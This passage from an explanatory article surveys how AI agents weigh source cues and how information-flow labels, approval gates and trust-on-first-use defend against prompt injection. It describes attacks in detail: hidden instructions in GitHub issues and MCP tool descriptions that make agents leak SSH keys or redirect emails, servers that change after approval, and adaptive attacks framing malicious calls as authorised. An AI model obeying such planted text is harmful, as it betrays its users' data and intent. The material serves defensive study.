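where φ is the push from the new evidence. A model that followed the rules of probability would have w = 1, because evidence should be added to what it already thought. The measured weights were between 0.30 and 0.85 when the user proposed the answer and between 0.00 and 0.44 when a tool did. For Gemma-4-E4B the weight under a tool result was zero, so how strongly it had leaned towards the right answer beforehand made no difference.

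How a user described the answer affected the models, but the name of the tool made little difference. All nine models adopted a wrong number more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", although nobody had run a calculator in either case. The median difference was about 18 percentage points.

Whether a model accepts a wrong answer can depend on the answer as well as its source. When the source was the same, Gemma-4-31B accepted 65% of wrong answers that matched its own most common mistake, but only 6% of comparable wrong answers that it seldom gave itself. An attacker who knows a model's usual errors can therefore rely less on the source cue.

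The weight that models give to tool results is a problem for agents that keep notes. Suppose the coding agent guesses that a function is unused, saves the guess to memory and looks it up a week later. The guess comes back as a tool result with a record number, although nobody has checked it. The same can happen to a claim passed from one agent to another. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) reports three studies on Claude Opus 5 motivated by this problem. In each conversation, Bronder asked the model for the colour code assigned to an item with a meaningless name. The model could give one of three codes or abstain, and Bronder planted a wrong code in different parts of the conversation.

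In the exploratory first study, Claude adopted the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when the code was in a tool result, and in none of 22 when it was in a statement that Claude appeared to have made earlier. In a repeat four days later, with a preregistered analysis, the results were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24. The difference held up, but the rate for tool results had halved, and Bronder couldn't establish why.

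In the third study, the opening message announced two records, a tool result and a piece of ordinary text in the same format, and told the model to inspect both. One of them contained the wrong code. Claude adopted it in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the text. Because the text reached 100%, the study could not have detected an advantage for the tool result, so it doesn't show that the two are equally persuasive. It does show that a claim can be persuasive without coming through a tool, since announcing the text as a record for the task was enough.

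Kawada and Kellis found a benefit from the tool channel and Bronder's third study did not, but the results are compatible. Both found that ordinary text has more influence when it reads like the output of a lookup or calculation. The earlier statement that Claude ignored, by contrast, read like an unsupported assertion.

Bronder tested one model on one artificial task, and the model could not have known that the planted code was wrong. Giving the only code available may have been sensible, so the adoption rates don't measure gullibility.

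### Names that models already favour

The sources in these experiments were anonymous, but agents mostly read material from named publishers. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from six providers by having them choose between items (news stories, research papers or products) with equivalent content but different named sources. Several models, particularly the larger ones, had strong preferences, and strong preferences tended to be similar across models.

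Some of this sensitivity to sources is good judgement, because an agent without knowledge of publishers' reputations would be worse at research. Averaged over pairings, models chose a paper from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was medicine and 19% when it was computer vision.

In other cases the source's name outweighed the content. Khan and colleagues gave models three articles on each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked them to pick one. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names between articles, the choices shifted with the names. A right-leaning article, for example, did better under a left-leaning outlet's name. Telling the model not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. More specific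 instructions worked better in a shopping task, where telling GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price raised its choice of the cheapest seller from 48% to 70%. However, that instruction gave the model a factor to focus on rather than one to ignore, as the news prompt did.

Models also carried their preferences over from an outlet's name to its web address and social media handle, provided these looked similar to the name. When they didn't, the preference could fail to carry over. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time by name but only 53% by its handle. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this reliance on appearance. A model may extend the real publisher's reputation to a lookalike domain.

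The models responded no more predictably to credentials. Some preferred sources with fewer followers, and models could rate an outlet differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age or its founding year. The twelve models were fairly small or are now old, and choosing an article, unlike choosing a package, is a matter of taste. The study shows that models bring their own source preferences to a task, but it does not show how those preferences affect security decisions.

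### Warnings about a source

An obvious defence against cues that raise a model's trust is to add one that should lower it. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small models with four-option multiple-choice questions. The researchers added a hint that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular option was correct. The professor's hint was the most persuasive, but the dog's was about as persuasive as the friend's.

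They then stated how accurate the source was. Suppose a source gives the right answer with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. A model that accepted this description and followed Bayes' rule would change the log-odds of the suggested option by

Δ = log(3r / (1 − r))

The correct shift towards a source's suggestion is zero when the source's accuracy r is 25%, the level of guessing, and negative below that, where a suggestion is a reason to choose something else. Both models tested, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B, moved towards the suggestion even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89 in log-odds, but the increase was 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

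When a source was described as a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the models still shifted towards its answer by an average of 0.44. That would raise the chance of choosing an option from 50% to about 61%. The dog's shift of at least 2 would have raised it to 88% or more, so the description removed most of the effect. In another test, Guo and colleagues placed the hints in a mock web page with a warning not to trust it, and the warning again reduced the shift without eliminating it. The models could move away from an answer, and did so when told that a professor had ruled it out. However, these were very small models answering quiz questions, so the remaining shift could be smaller in the models that run most agents.

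Larger models can also judge a source to be untrustworthy and then act on its claims. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, wrote 196 false notices about things like payments, passwords and schedule changes, and paired each with a genuine one. Five models rated each notice's credibility on a seven-point scale, and then a user asked them to act on it using simulated tools. The models acted harmfully on between 27% (Gemini-3.6-Flash) and 99% (Qwen3-14B) of the notices they had themselves rated 3 or lower. Leaving out the rating step increased harmful actions by an average of 15 percentage points, so asking for a rating was already a mild defence. Some of this is obedience to the user, who had asked for the action, since models took fewer actions of every kind without that request.

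A general warning about false notices significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, but the loss of legitimate actions varied widely. In Gemma-2-27B, harmful actions fell from 72% to 52% and legitimate ones from 99% to 92%. In Gemini-3.6-Flash, harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but legitimate ones fell from 89% to 48%. Given 100 false notices and 100 genuine ones, the warning would prevent 22 harmful actions and 41 legitimate ones in Gemini. Most of an agent's messages are genuine, so in practice it would lose even more legitimate actions for each harmful one avoided, although one wrong payment may cost more than many delayed ones.

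Other warnings have also lowered trust indiscriminately. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested system prompts on six models reading sources that contained impossible statistics. A general instruction to evaluate sources critically had no measurable effect. Prompts that listed what to check made some models trust both impossible and valid figures less.

In Bronder's first study, one version of a tool result had ten extra fields, which included an "unchecked" label and cautioned against treating retrieval as verification. Claude adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials with these fields, compared with 14 without them. When the planted code was correct, Claude gave it in only 3 of 12 trials with the fields, compared with 11 without them. The fields made Claude abstain more often, but mostly when it should have answered. The study had few trials and added all ten fields at once, so it can't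 show that such labels never help.

### Who can write the cue

These experiments show fairly consistently that models adjust to source cues, sometimes in the right direction, but that an attacker can write many of the cues that affect them most. The stranger on the issue page can write in the style of the project's programmer, attribute a claim to a verified source, or format it like a database record. Kawada and Kellis make the same point about their calculator result. Models give a text extra trust because of the origin it claims, whether or not anyone has authenticated that origin, so whoever controls the text can gain that trust.

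Any plan to have the model itself relax when an input's origin looks good assumes that a good-looking origin is evidence of a good one. For the cues in these studies, that is true only while nobody is trying to exploit them. Honest labels helped somewhat in Liao and colleagues' tasks, but a label helps only if outsiders can't write one like it. Software can enforce this for tags by stripping out counterfeits, but it can't do the same for tone of voice.

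An agent can also test a claim by checking its content, and an attacker has less control over that check. Before the first of the three studies, Bronder ran 144 conversations in which Claude had a tool for looking up the correct code. Claude used the tool and answered correctly every time, including in the 96 trials with a wrong code planted. The ways of presenting a claim that had swayed the model elsewhere made no difference here. However, the conditions were ideal, since the tool was free, always right and openly offered. The prompts also differed from those in the later studies.

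Checking seems to help much less when it only produces a verdict inside the model. Kawada and Kellis gave models proposed solutions to logic puzzles and asked them, separately, to judge the solutions and to solve the puzzles. When solving, models adopted 93% to 100% of the invalid solutions that they had correctly rejected when judging. In Kanaan and colleagues' study, models also acted on notices they had rated as untrustworthy. Bronder's tool, by contrast, supplied the right answer, which the model could use instead of the false one. When no right answer is available, software outside the model may have to block the action if a check fails.

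## Origin labels that follow data through an agent

Software outside the model can block an action regardless of how the model assessed the input that prompted it. The software labels each input on arrival, carries the label to whatever the agent derives from that input, and checks the labels before a tool runs. Computer scientists call this information-flow control, and Dorothy Denning described its mathematics in 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a system called FIDES.

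FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records how much its sources are trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may see it.

### How labels combine

The rule for integrity is that an output is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input:

I(output) = min(I(input₁), …, I(inputₙ))

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context a model used to write a given sentence, so the software assumes that the model used all of it. It therefore labels a summary of ten trusted files and one stranger's comment as untrusted, even if the comment contributed nothing.

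Confidentiality labels also become stricter as data mixes. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a text that draws on both.

Integrity rules of this kind go back to a 1977 report by Kenneth Biba. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains how Biba's two rules apply to agents. A program that reads data below its integrity level drops to the level of that data, and no program may write to anything above its level. A coding agent that reads a stranger's comment therefore drops to the stranger's level and can no longer take actions that require the user's level, though it can still read data at any level.

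Under this scheme, suspicion depends only on the source. The scheme stops untrusted data from leading to a consequential action, however harmless the data looks, and doesn't check trusted data any further, so the whole defence depends on the labels being right.

### An issue-triage agent, step by step

In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. The agent can read issues, read and write files, and post comments. Its developer labels issue text as untrusted and file contents as private. The developer also blocks the file-writing tool when the context is untrusted and the comment tool when the context is private.

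An attacker opens an issue that looks like an ordinary report of a failed build but ends with hidden instructions to read the project's secrets and post them in a reply. Suppose the model follows these instructions.

| What the agent does | Label on the new content | Label on the whole context | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives its task | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | Nothing to check |
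| Reads the issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allows it |
| Reads the secrets file | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Allows it |
| Tries to post the secrets | None | Untrusted, private | Blocks it, because the context is private |
| Tries to overwrite a build file instead | None | Untrusted, private | Blocks it, because the context is untrusted |

The report and the hidden instructions get the same label because they arrived in the same tool result, so the software doesn't need to identify which sentences are hostile. In this example the developer also lets the user override a block, so the user sees a prompt naming the blocked tool and the label that caused the block.

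The limit on the comment tool concerns only secrecy, so on its own it would still let a fooled agent post a false statement that contained nothing private. Microsoft's introduction describes the comment tool as blocked whenever untrusted text is in the context, but under that rule an agent would need approval to reply to any issue it had read.

The file-writing tool has a similar problem. The agent has this tool to fix obvious typos, but if it learns about a typo from an issue, reading the issue makes the context untrusted and the software blocks the fix. Microsoft acknowledges that the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the issue from the context. An agent that works through twenty issues in one run would be unable to use the tool after reading the first.

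### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

The context stays trusted if untrusted text never enters it. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. The first plans and calls tools, but sees a placeholder instead of the untrusted text. The second is quarantined, with no tools, and reads the text to do jobs like summarising it. The planner sees the summary only as another placeholder, and the software substitutes the real text when a tool needs it. An agent can then summarise three emails and send the result to a colleague without its planner reading them. Microsoft's release does this by default, though the example above turns it off.

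In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, a planner writes a program from the user's request, and a special interpreter runs it while tracking where each value came from and who may read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. FIDES is more flexible because its planner may open a placeholder, although doing so lowers the label on its context. The planner can also have the quarantined model answer a restricted question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes or no is too short to carry an instruction, so a developer might allow the agent to act on it, although an attacker could still influence the answer.

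Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, with attacks planted in the data. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it solved 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

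Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an undefended agent running GPT-4o. Hiding untrusted text from the planner reduced that to 21 without any checks on tool calls. Some attacks still succeeded because the planner sometimes opened a placeholder and obeyed the text inside. With the checks on, they counted none, after inspecting and discounting three successes that AgentDojo's automatic scoring had recorded. The cases they discounted across all the systems included calls that the software had blocked, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that altered a text without changing what the agent did.

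The table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking it. A task depends on data if the agent has to see a tool's result to know what to do next.

| Task suite | Tasks that depend on data | No defence | Labels and checks, nothing hidden | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 44% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
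| Slack | 43% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding the text recovered some of the lost performance in three suites but reduced performance in travel, because many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context anyway and GPT-4o often mishandled the placeholders. Using o1, a stronger model, raised the travel score under FIDES from 41% to 68%, so part of the performance loss should shrink as models improve.

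Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file lowers the agent's integrity level, so the software blocks the payment, as the policy requires. These tasks resemble the context-dependent tasks in AgentPI, where the user asks the agent to act on what it finds. Labels can't distinguish the instructions the user wanted followed from instructions an attacker added to the same file.

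An agent protected from untrusted influence can also still make bad decisions. In one task, the user asked the agent to change the password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The agent looked at amounts and dates but left the descriptions hidden, decided that a large payment looked suspicious, and changed the password. This counted as a success on the benchmark and broke no rule, but the agent had not read the descriptions, which were the evidence most likely to settle the question.

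These systems let some harms through by design. A poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary, which the user may act on. An observer may also learn something private from which tools the agent calls, even if the software never sends the private data itself. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, including one in which an attacker triggers an error.

### Labelling each argument

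Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to determine the body of the email but should not affect who receives it. A check that gives one verdict on the whole tool call must either block the task or let the page determine the recipient.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, address this with a system called PACT. It gives each argument of a tool call a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and each role has a minimum level of trust. For an argument with value v, the software requires

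τ(v) ≥ τ_min(role)

where τ(v) is the lowest trust level among the sources that contributed to v. The sources stay attached over several tool calls, so an address that the agent copied from a web page into a file remains an address from a web page. When Fan and colleagues removed this tracking in a controlled test, security fell from 100% to 80%. Without the roles, security stayed at 100% but the agent completed only 40% of legitimate tasks.

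The PACT paper describes FIDES as judging each tool call as a whole, but FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues, can also require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message. PACT's main practical addition is to work out each argument's role automatically from the tools' descriptions.

PACT made no errors on 17 test scenarios when correct labels were supplied by hand. Fan and colleagues then ran it on AgentDojo with automatic labels, alongside their own version of CaMeL.

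| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | With CaMeL | With PACT | Successful attacks out of 27, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 2 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% | 3 |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 3 |

PACT clearly interfered less with the agents' work than this version of CaMeL did. The security results are much weaker evidence, because the undefended agents fell for only one to three of the 27 attacks, so a defence could get a perfect score by stopping just one. Fan and colleagues also report these results inconsistently. Their table shows no successful attacks against PACT, but their text gives its security on Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus as 96.3%, which would mean one successful attack on each model.

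CaMeL's developers reported a loss of seven percentage points, while Fan and colleagues' version lost between 9 and 31. The models and implementations differed, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the loss strict labelling would cause in another agent.

### Raising a label by approval

When the labels block something the user wants, the usual solution is to ask the user. In Biba's terms, a trusted party raises the integrity of the data or permits one action that its label would otherwise block.

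Kolluri and colleagues compare these two options. Suppose an email lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential tool call. If the agent reads the email as untrusted text, the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email instead, the software relabels it as trusted, and the agent can do all ten tasks after asking the user once. Their system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES by telling the planner what the labels and policies are, so it can choose the option that interrupts the user less.

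With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32, hiding untrusted text as FIDES does reduced it to 19, and Prudentia reduced it to about 17. The share of tasks that the agent completed without asking for any approval rose from 24% to 36% with labels, 50% with FIDES-style hiding and 59% with Prudentia. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19 against 37) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73% against 76%).

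In a second benchmark, WASP, the agent had to comment on or upvote a post on a simulated website. Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals. Without a defense, 15% to 61% of attacks diverted the agent, depending on the model and the site. The tasks suited Prudentia because an agent can upvote a post without reading it.

These comparisons make a good case for labels, which save work if developers would otherwise ask the user about every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this benefit because they compared an undefended agent, which never needed permission, with a labelled agent that could never ask for help.

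But the counts measure how often the agent interrupts the user, not whether the user decides well. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve legitimate requests and stop malicious ones. They acknowledge that people may approve out of habit, and leave the design of the prompts to future work. Endorsement reduces the number of prompts but makes each mistake more harmful. If the email contains an eleventh item that the user overlooked, the agent could carry it out without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues don't let users relabel private data as public in the same way, because whether it is safe to share depends on the particular action.

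A narrower approval can limit the damage. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) designed one for agents that run continuously and keep memories, learned skills and scheduled jobs. In their main example, a stranger's email recommends a daily health check and includes a web address. The agent saves a note about it. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the check from the email, and it schedules a job that reports to that web address. The owner asked for the job but never chose where it would send data.

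In their design, every stored item keeps tags for the channel, person and device it came from, and anything derived from it inherits them. Let Π be the set of all source tags that contributed to an action, and T the set of sources that the owner trusts. The gate allows the action only if

Π ⊆ T, or the owner has approved this exact action.

The approval contains a digest of the action's type, inputs, arguments and destination. It expires, works only once, and arrives through a separate device that the model can't control. If the agent changed the web address after the owner approved the job, the digest would no longer match.

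Maloyan and Namiot prove that every action the gate allows either has only trusted sources or has a fresh approval, provided that seven assumptions hold. The most demanding assumption is probably that every read and write passes through the gate's software. Their prototype covers five of the ten places where the software would have to intervene, and it passes 42 software tests. They haven't yet measured how many attacks it stops in use or how many tasks it causes the agent to fail. They also tested the simpler alternative of putting a security warning in the model's context, and the model still scheduled the attacker's job in 19 of 20 trials.

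The gate could require approval too often, because it counts everything that has entered the model's context since the session began as a source of each action, and summaries inherit the tags of what they summarise. An agent that reads its owner's email all day might need approval for most of what it does afterwards.

### Who assigns the first label

Each of these systems starts from labels that something else supplies. FIDES labels user messages as trusted by default, so an error report that the programmer pasted in without reading it all would get the same label as the user's own words, and no later check would revisit that label. A developer can label a message differently, but only if they know that the user pasted part of it.

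Developers also forget labels. When Microsoft released FIDES, it warned that the framework would treat a tool without a label as trusted. Microsoft's documentation now lists untrusted as the default for unlabelled tool output, so forgetting a label makes the agent less useful rather than less secure. An individual content item with no label still counts as trusted, which is appropriate for text the developer wrote but not for text from other sources.

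A label can also be too broad. In the triage example, everything the file-reading tool returns counts as trusted. A coding agent that used the same label would trust the README of a package it had just downloaded as much as the programmer's own code.

Most of the published results avoid this difficulty. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels were correct everywhere an attack could appear. PACT's automatic labelling is more realistic. On 20 real tools, it identified the source correctly 77.4% of the time and the argument's role 87.1% of the time. When unsure, it chooses the more cautious label, so many of its errors should block legitimate work rather than let attacks through. But Fan and colleagues found that the most important remaining failure was trusting tool outputs too much.

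### Labels inside the model

Labels can also act inside the model. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, changed the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, so that it takes a token's origin as an input alongside the token itself. The application assigns each token to one of four rings: system prompt, the model's own output, user input and other permitted content, or untrusted content. The model adds a learned code for the ring to each token's representation. It also uses the rings in attention, the step that determines how strongly one token draws on another. The attention score from token i to token j becomes

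aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

The first term is the usual score, which depends only on content. The second term depends only on the two tokens' rings. It is strongly negative when the model's own output or the user's text would draw on untrusted text. Unlike a written role tag, this term applies regardless of how the text is worded.

In LLaMA-3-8B, attack success fell from 32.5% to 0.7% on examples similar to the training data, and from between 17% and 24% to 0.03% or less on three other datasets. Zhang and colleagues also tried two attacks that used full access to the model to search for effective wording. These succeeded about half the time against the original model and about 1.5% of the time against the modified one, where an attacker can change the words but not the ring. When the researchers set B to zero in the trained model, attack success rose to between 68% and 90%, so most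 of the protection comes from that term.

The results depend heavily on how the researchers assigned the rings. In their training examples, they put the injected sentence in the untrusted ring and the document around it in the permitted one, so the label marked exactly which sentence to ignore. In a real application, the only information available would be that the whole document came from outside. Putting the whole document in the untrusted ring would make the model suppress the useful content along with the attack, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest dividing sources into finer rings, but somebody would still have to decide which documents to trust.

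Nobody has measured how this design affects the number of tasks an agent completes. Zhang and colleagues instead had a model compare chat answers from the modified and original models, with a score of 50% meaning equal quality. Three of the four modified models scored between 49% and 61%, and Mistral-7B scored 43%. The chat prompts didn't require the models to use anything from an untrusted document.

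### An attacker who knows the defence

Most of the AgentDojo results come from attacks that predate the defence, so they don't show how well it would stop attackers who adapt to it. Narisetty and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve earlier defences, which relied on training models or filtering text. Software that checks labels should be harder to beat, since persuasive wording doesn't change a label, but this needs testing.

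Narisetty and colleagues tested a related system, *Progent* (2025), by Shi and colleagues. In Progent, a language model writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, meant to give the agent only the permissions its task needs. Ordinary software enforces the rules. The language model can revise them after a tool returns a result, and an attacker can target that step.

The researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, pairing each task with every attack in its suite. They then wrote an adaptive attack that presented the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step, hoping the rule-writing model would permit it.

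| Task suite | Attack success, no defence | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent cut attack success to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better on average than the ordinary one. But the agent completed two fifths fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls. In the office suite, Progent halved the number of completed tasks, although the attacks there never worked on this model even without it.

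The low rate for the adaptive attack is hard to interpret. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the request sound routine also made it less forceful, so the agent may have ignored it before Progent needed to block anything. A stronger agent might have carried it out. The same small model also wrote Progent's rules, and a better one might write tighter rules or be fooled in other ways. Three repeated runs gave similar results, but they all used the same tasks and handwritten template. An attacker who used software to try thousands of wordings would be a much harder test. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools on this kind of defence, call their result preliminary and say it doesn't establish that such defences can withstand a determined attacker.

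The test is also weak evidence about origin labels, because Progent checks the content of a call and not where its arguments came from. If its rules allow payments to any account, it will allow one to an account number that the agent found in a stranger's email. Narisetty and colleagues suggest adding provenance to this kind of check, but software that monitors only the tools can't detect how the model turned the stranger's text into an argument, so it would have to guess the source or treat the argument as untrusted.

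## Trust on first use and trust earned over time

Every labelling system needs someone to decide which sources to trust, and few users want to decide about the same source twice. Trust on first use lets them decide once. The software accepts an identity or item at first contact, stores a record of it, and flags it only if it later changes. Agents do this when they ask a user to approve a tool or project folder once, but they often record too little about what the user approved.

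### What SSH remembers

The best-known example is SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Each server has a pair of public and private keys. When a client first connects, it shows the user a fingerprint of the public key and asks whether to continue. If the user agrees, the client saves the key with the server's name. On later visits, the server must prove that it holds the matching private key. If it presents a different key, the client prints a prominent warning and, by default, refuses to connect until the user deletes the saved key.

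Trust on first use stops an attacker who gets between the user and the server after the first visit, because that attacker doesn't have the server's private key. It doesn't stop one who was already there at the first visit, because the client saves the attacker's key and warns the user only when the real server later answers. It also can't detect someone who has broken into the server, since the key stays the same. Users can guard against an attacker at the first visit by checking the key's fingerprint another way, such as by phoning the administrator, but few do.

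The warning is hard to interpret because servers also change keys for innocent reasons, such as a reinstalled operating system. At the DEF CON security conference in 2010, a former SSH developer complained that users accept the new key every time because the cause is always a misconfigured server. Better measurements than this anecdote come from related systems. In *When SIGNAL Hits the Fan*, Schröder and colleagues (2016) simulated an attack on users of Signal, a messaging app that also remembers keys. Of the 28 participants, 21 failed to verify the other person's key correctly.

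In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied how people responded to browser warnings about bad certificates. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of them and Firefox users about 33%. Firefox required more clicks to continue and remembered exceptions by default, so its users saw fewer repeats of warnings they had already dismissed. Either feature could explain part of the gap, as could differences between the two groups of users. The lower figure at least shows that people don't ignore every warning.

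### Approving a tool server

Agents get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside programs called servers. Each server describes its tools, and the model reads the descriptions to decide what to call and how. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) showed that a server could hide hostile instructions in a description, while users typically saw only a simplified version. In one test, the coding agent Cursor read the user's private SSH keys and sent them to the server as part of a request to add two numbers.

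A server can also change the description after the user approves the server. In a later demonstration by Invariant Labs, a server offered a random fact of the day when the user installed it, then switched to a hostile description the second time it started. The user had approved the server, but the approval was not tied to a particular description.

A server that changes can also alter how the model uses other servers' tools, because all the descriptions sit in the same context. When Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a hostile arithmetic server, the arithmetic tool's description made Cursor send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient.

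A flaw in Cursor, CVE-2025-54136, shows the risk of an approval that covers only a name. A project can include a configuration file that lists tool servers and the command that starts each one. Cursor asked the user to approve a server the first time it appeared. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor then trusted any later entry with the same name, even if the command was different. Someone who could edit a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor would run the new command without asking whenever the colleague opened the project. GCVE (2025), a database of software flaws, lists versions 1.2.4 and earlier as affected.

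Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. They found that any change to the entry, even an added space, now triggers a new prompt, so approval applies to the entry's exact text rather than just its name.

Attacks that changed a tool's description after approval were at first known only from demonstrations, and as of April 2026 the security vendor PolicyLayer had found no publicly named victim. That August, *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) described an active campaign in which one GitHub account submitted 23 pull requests, or proposed changes, to unrelated projects within 74 minutes. Most added a tool server for formatting and summarising text. The server behaved normally for three tool calls and then began returning instructions to look for passwords and keys, so a short inspection would have found nothing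 wrong. None of the 23 proposals had been merged when Fogel reviewed them, so the case shows that attackers use the technique but not that it has worked.

### Trusting a whole folder

When a coding agent first opens a project, it usually seeks a broader approval by asking whether the user trusts the folder. Besides code to read, the folder can define tool servers, as well as hooks, which are commands the agent runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. It can also contain skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that teach the agent a task. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) mentions an earlier finding that commands embedded in a skill could run before the model saw the skill's text.

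According to Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI all started a project's tool servers as soon as the user accepted a prompt to trust the folder. Claude Code used to warn about tool servers and let the user trust the folder without them, but Anthropic removed that warning in version 2.1. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* notes that Gemini's prompt listed the servers by name, Cursor's mentioned them in general terms, and Copilot's left them out. All four prompts defaulted to trusting the folder.

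The folder also keeps changing after the user has trusted it. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes an open-source maintainer who trusts their own project folder and starts using Claude Code. Months later, they switch to a branch containing a stranger's pull request to review it. When they open Claude Code, it starts whatever tool servers that branch defines, before the maintainer types anything.

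Immersive Labs reported this to Anthropic, which replied that the behaviour was "working as designed". Anthropic said that trusting a folder covers its configuration and anything the user later checks out into it, including other branches, and that malicious changes to a trusted project are outside the prompt's threat model. It added that the code editor VS Code treats trusted folders the same way. Immersive Labs accepts Anthropic's description but objects to the policy, because a maintainer who trusts a project hasn't agreed to trust every branch that anyone proposes for it.

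Other approvals in Claude Code can also stay in force after the content the user saw has changed. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, the permission usually applies across the whole repository. If the command runs the project's tests, it will presumably stay approved after someone rewrites the tests. Edits to hooks take effect in a running session without a restart.

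OpenAI's Codex handles trust in hooks separately from trust in the folder. Since version 0.129.0, it has stored a cryptographic hash of each hook's definition and skipped any hook that is new or changed until the user reviews it. But Datadog Security Labs points out that the hash doesn't cover the scripts a hook calls, so an attacker could change a script without triggering a new review. Datadog also found that Codex started a trusted project's tool servers without this extra review.

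| What the user approves | What the software remembers | What can change without a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SSH server | Its public key | Anything the server does |
| Tool server in Cursor 1.2.4 or earlier | Its name | The command that starts it |
| Tool server in Cursor 1.3 | The exact text of its entry | The program that the command starts |
| Hook in Codex | A hash of its definition | Any script the definition calls |
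| Project folder in Claude Code | The folder | Its hooks, skills and tool servers |

### ChainDrop and trusted repositories

The ChainDrop worm exploited this weakness on 4 August 2026. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) traces its start to the GitHub account of the developer who maintains keyv, a JavaScript package with over 150 million weekly downloads. At 09:02 UTC, an attacker who controlled the account added the malware to the project. Two minutes later, the attacker added startup files for Claude Code and VS Code. These would launch a copy of the malware when a developer started a Claude Code session or opened the folder in VS Code, even if the developer installed nothing.

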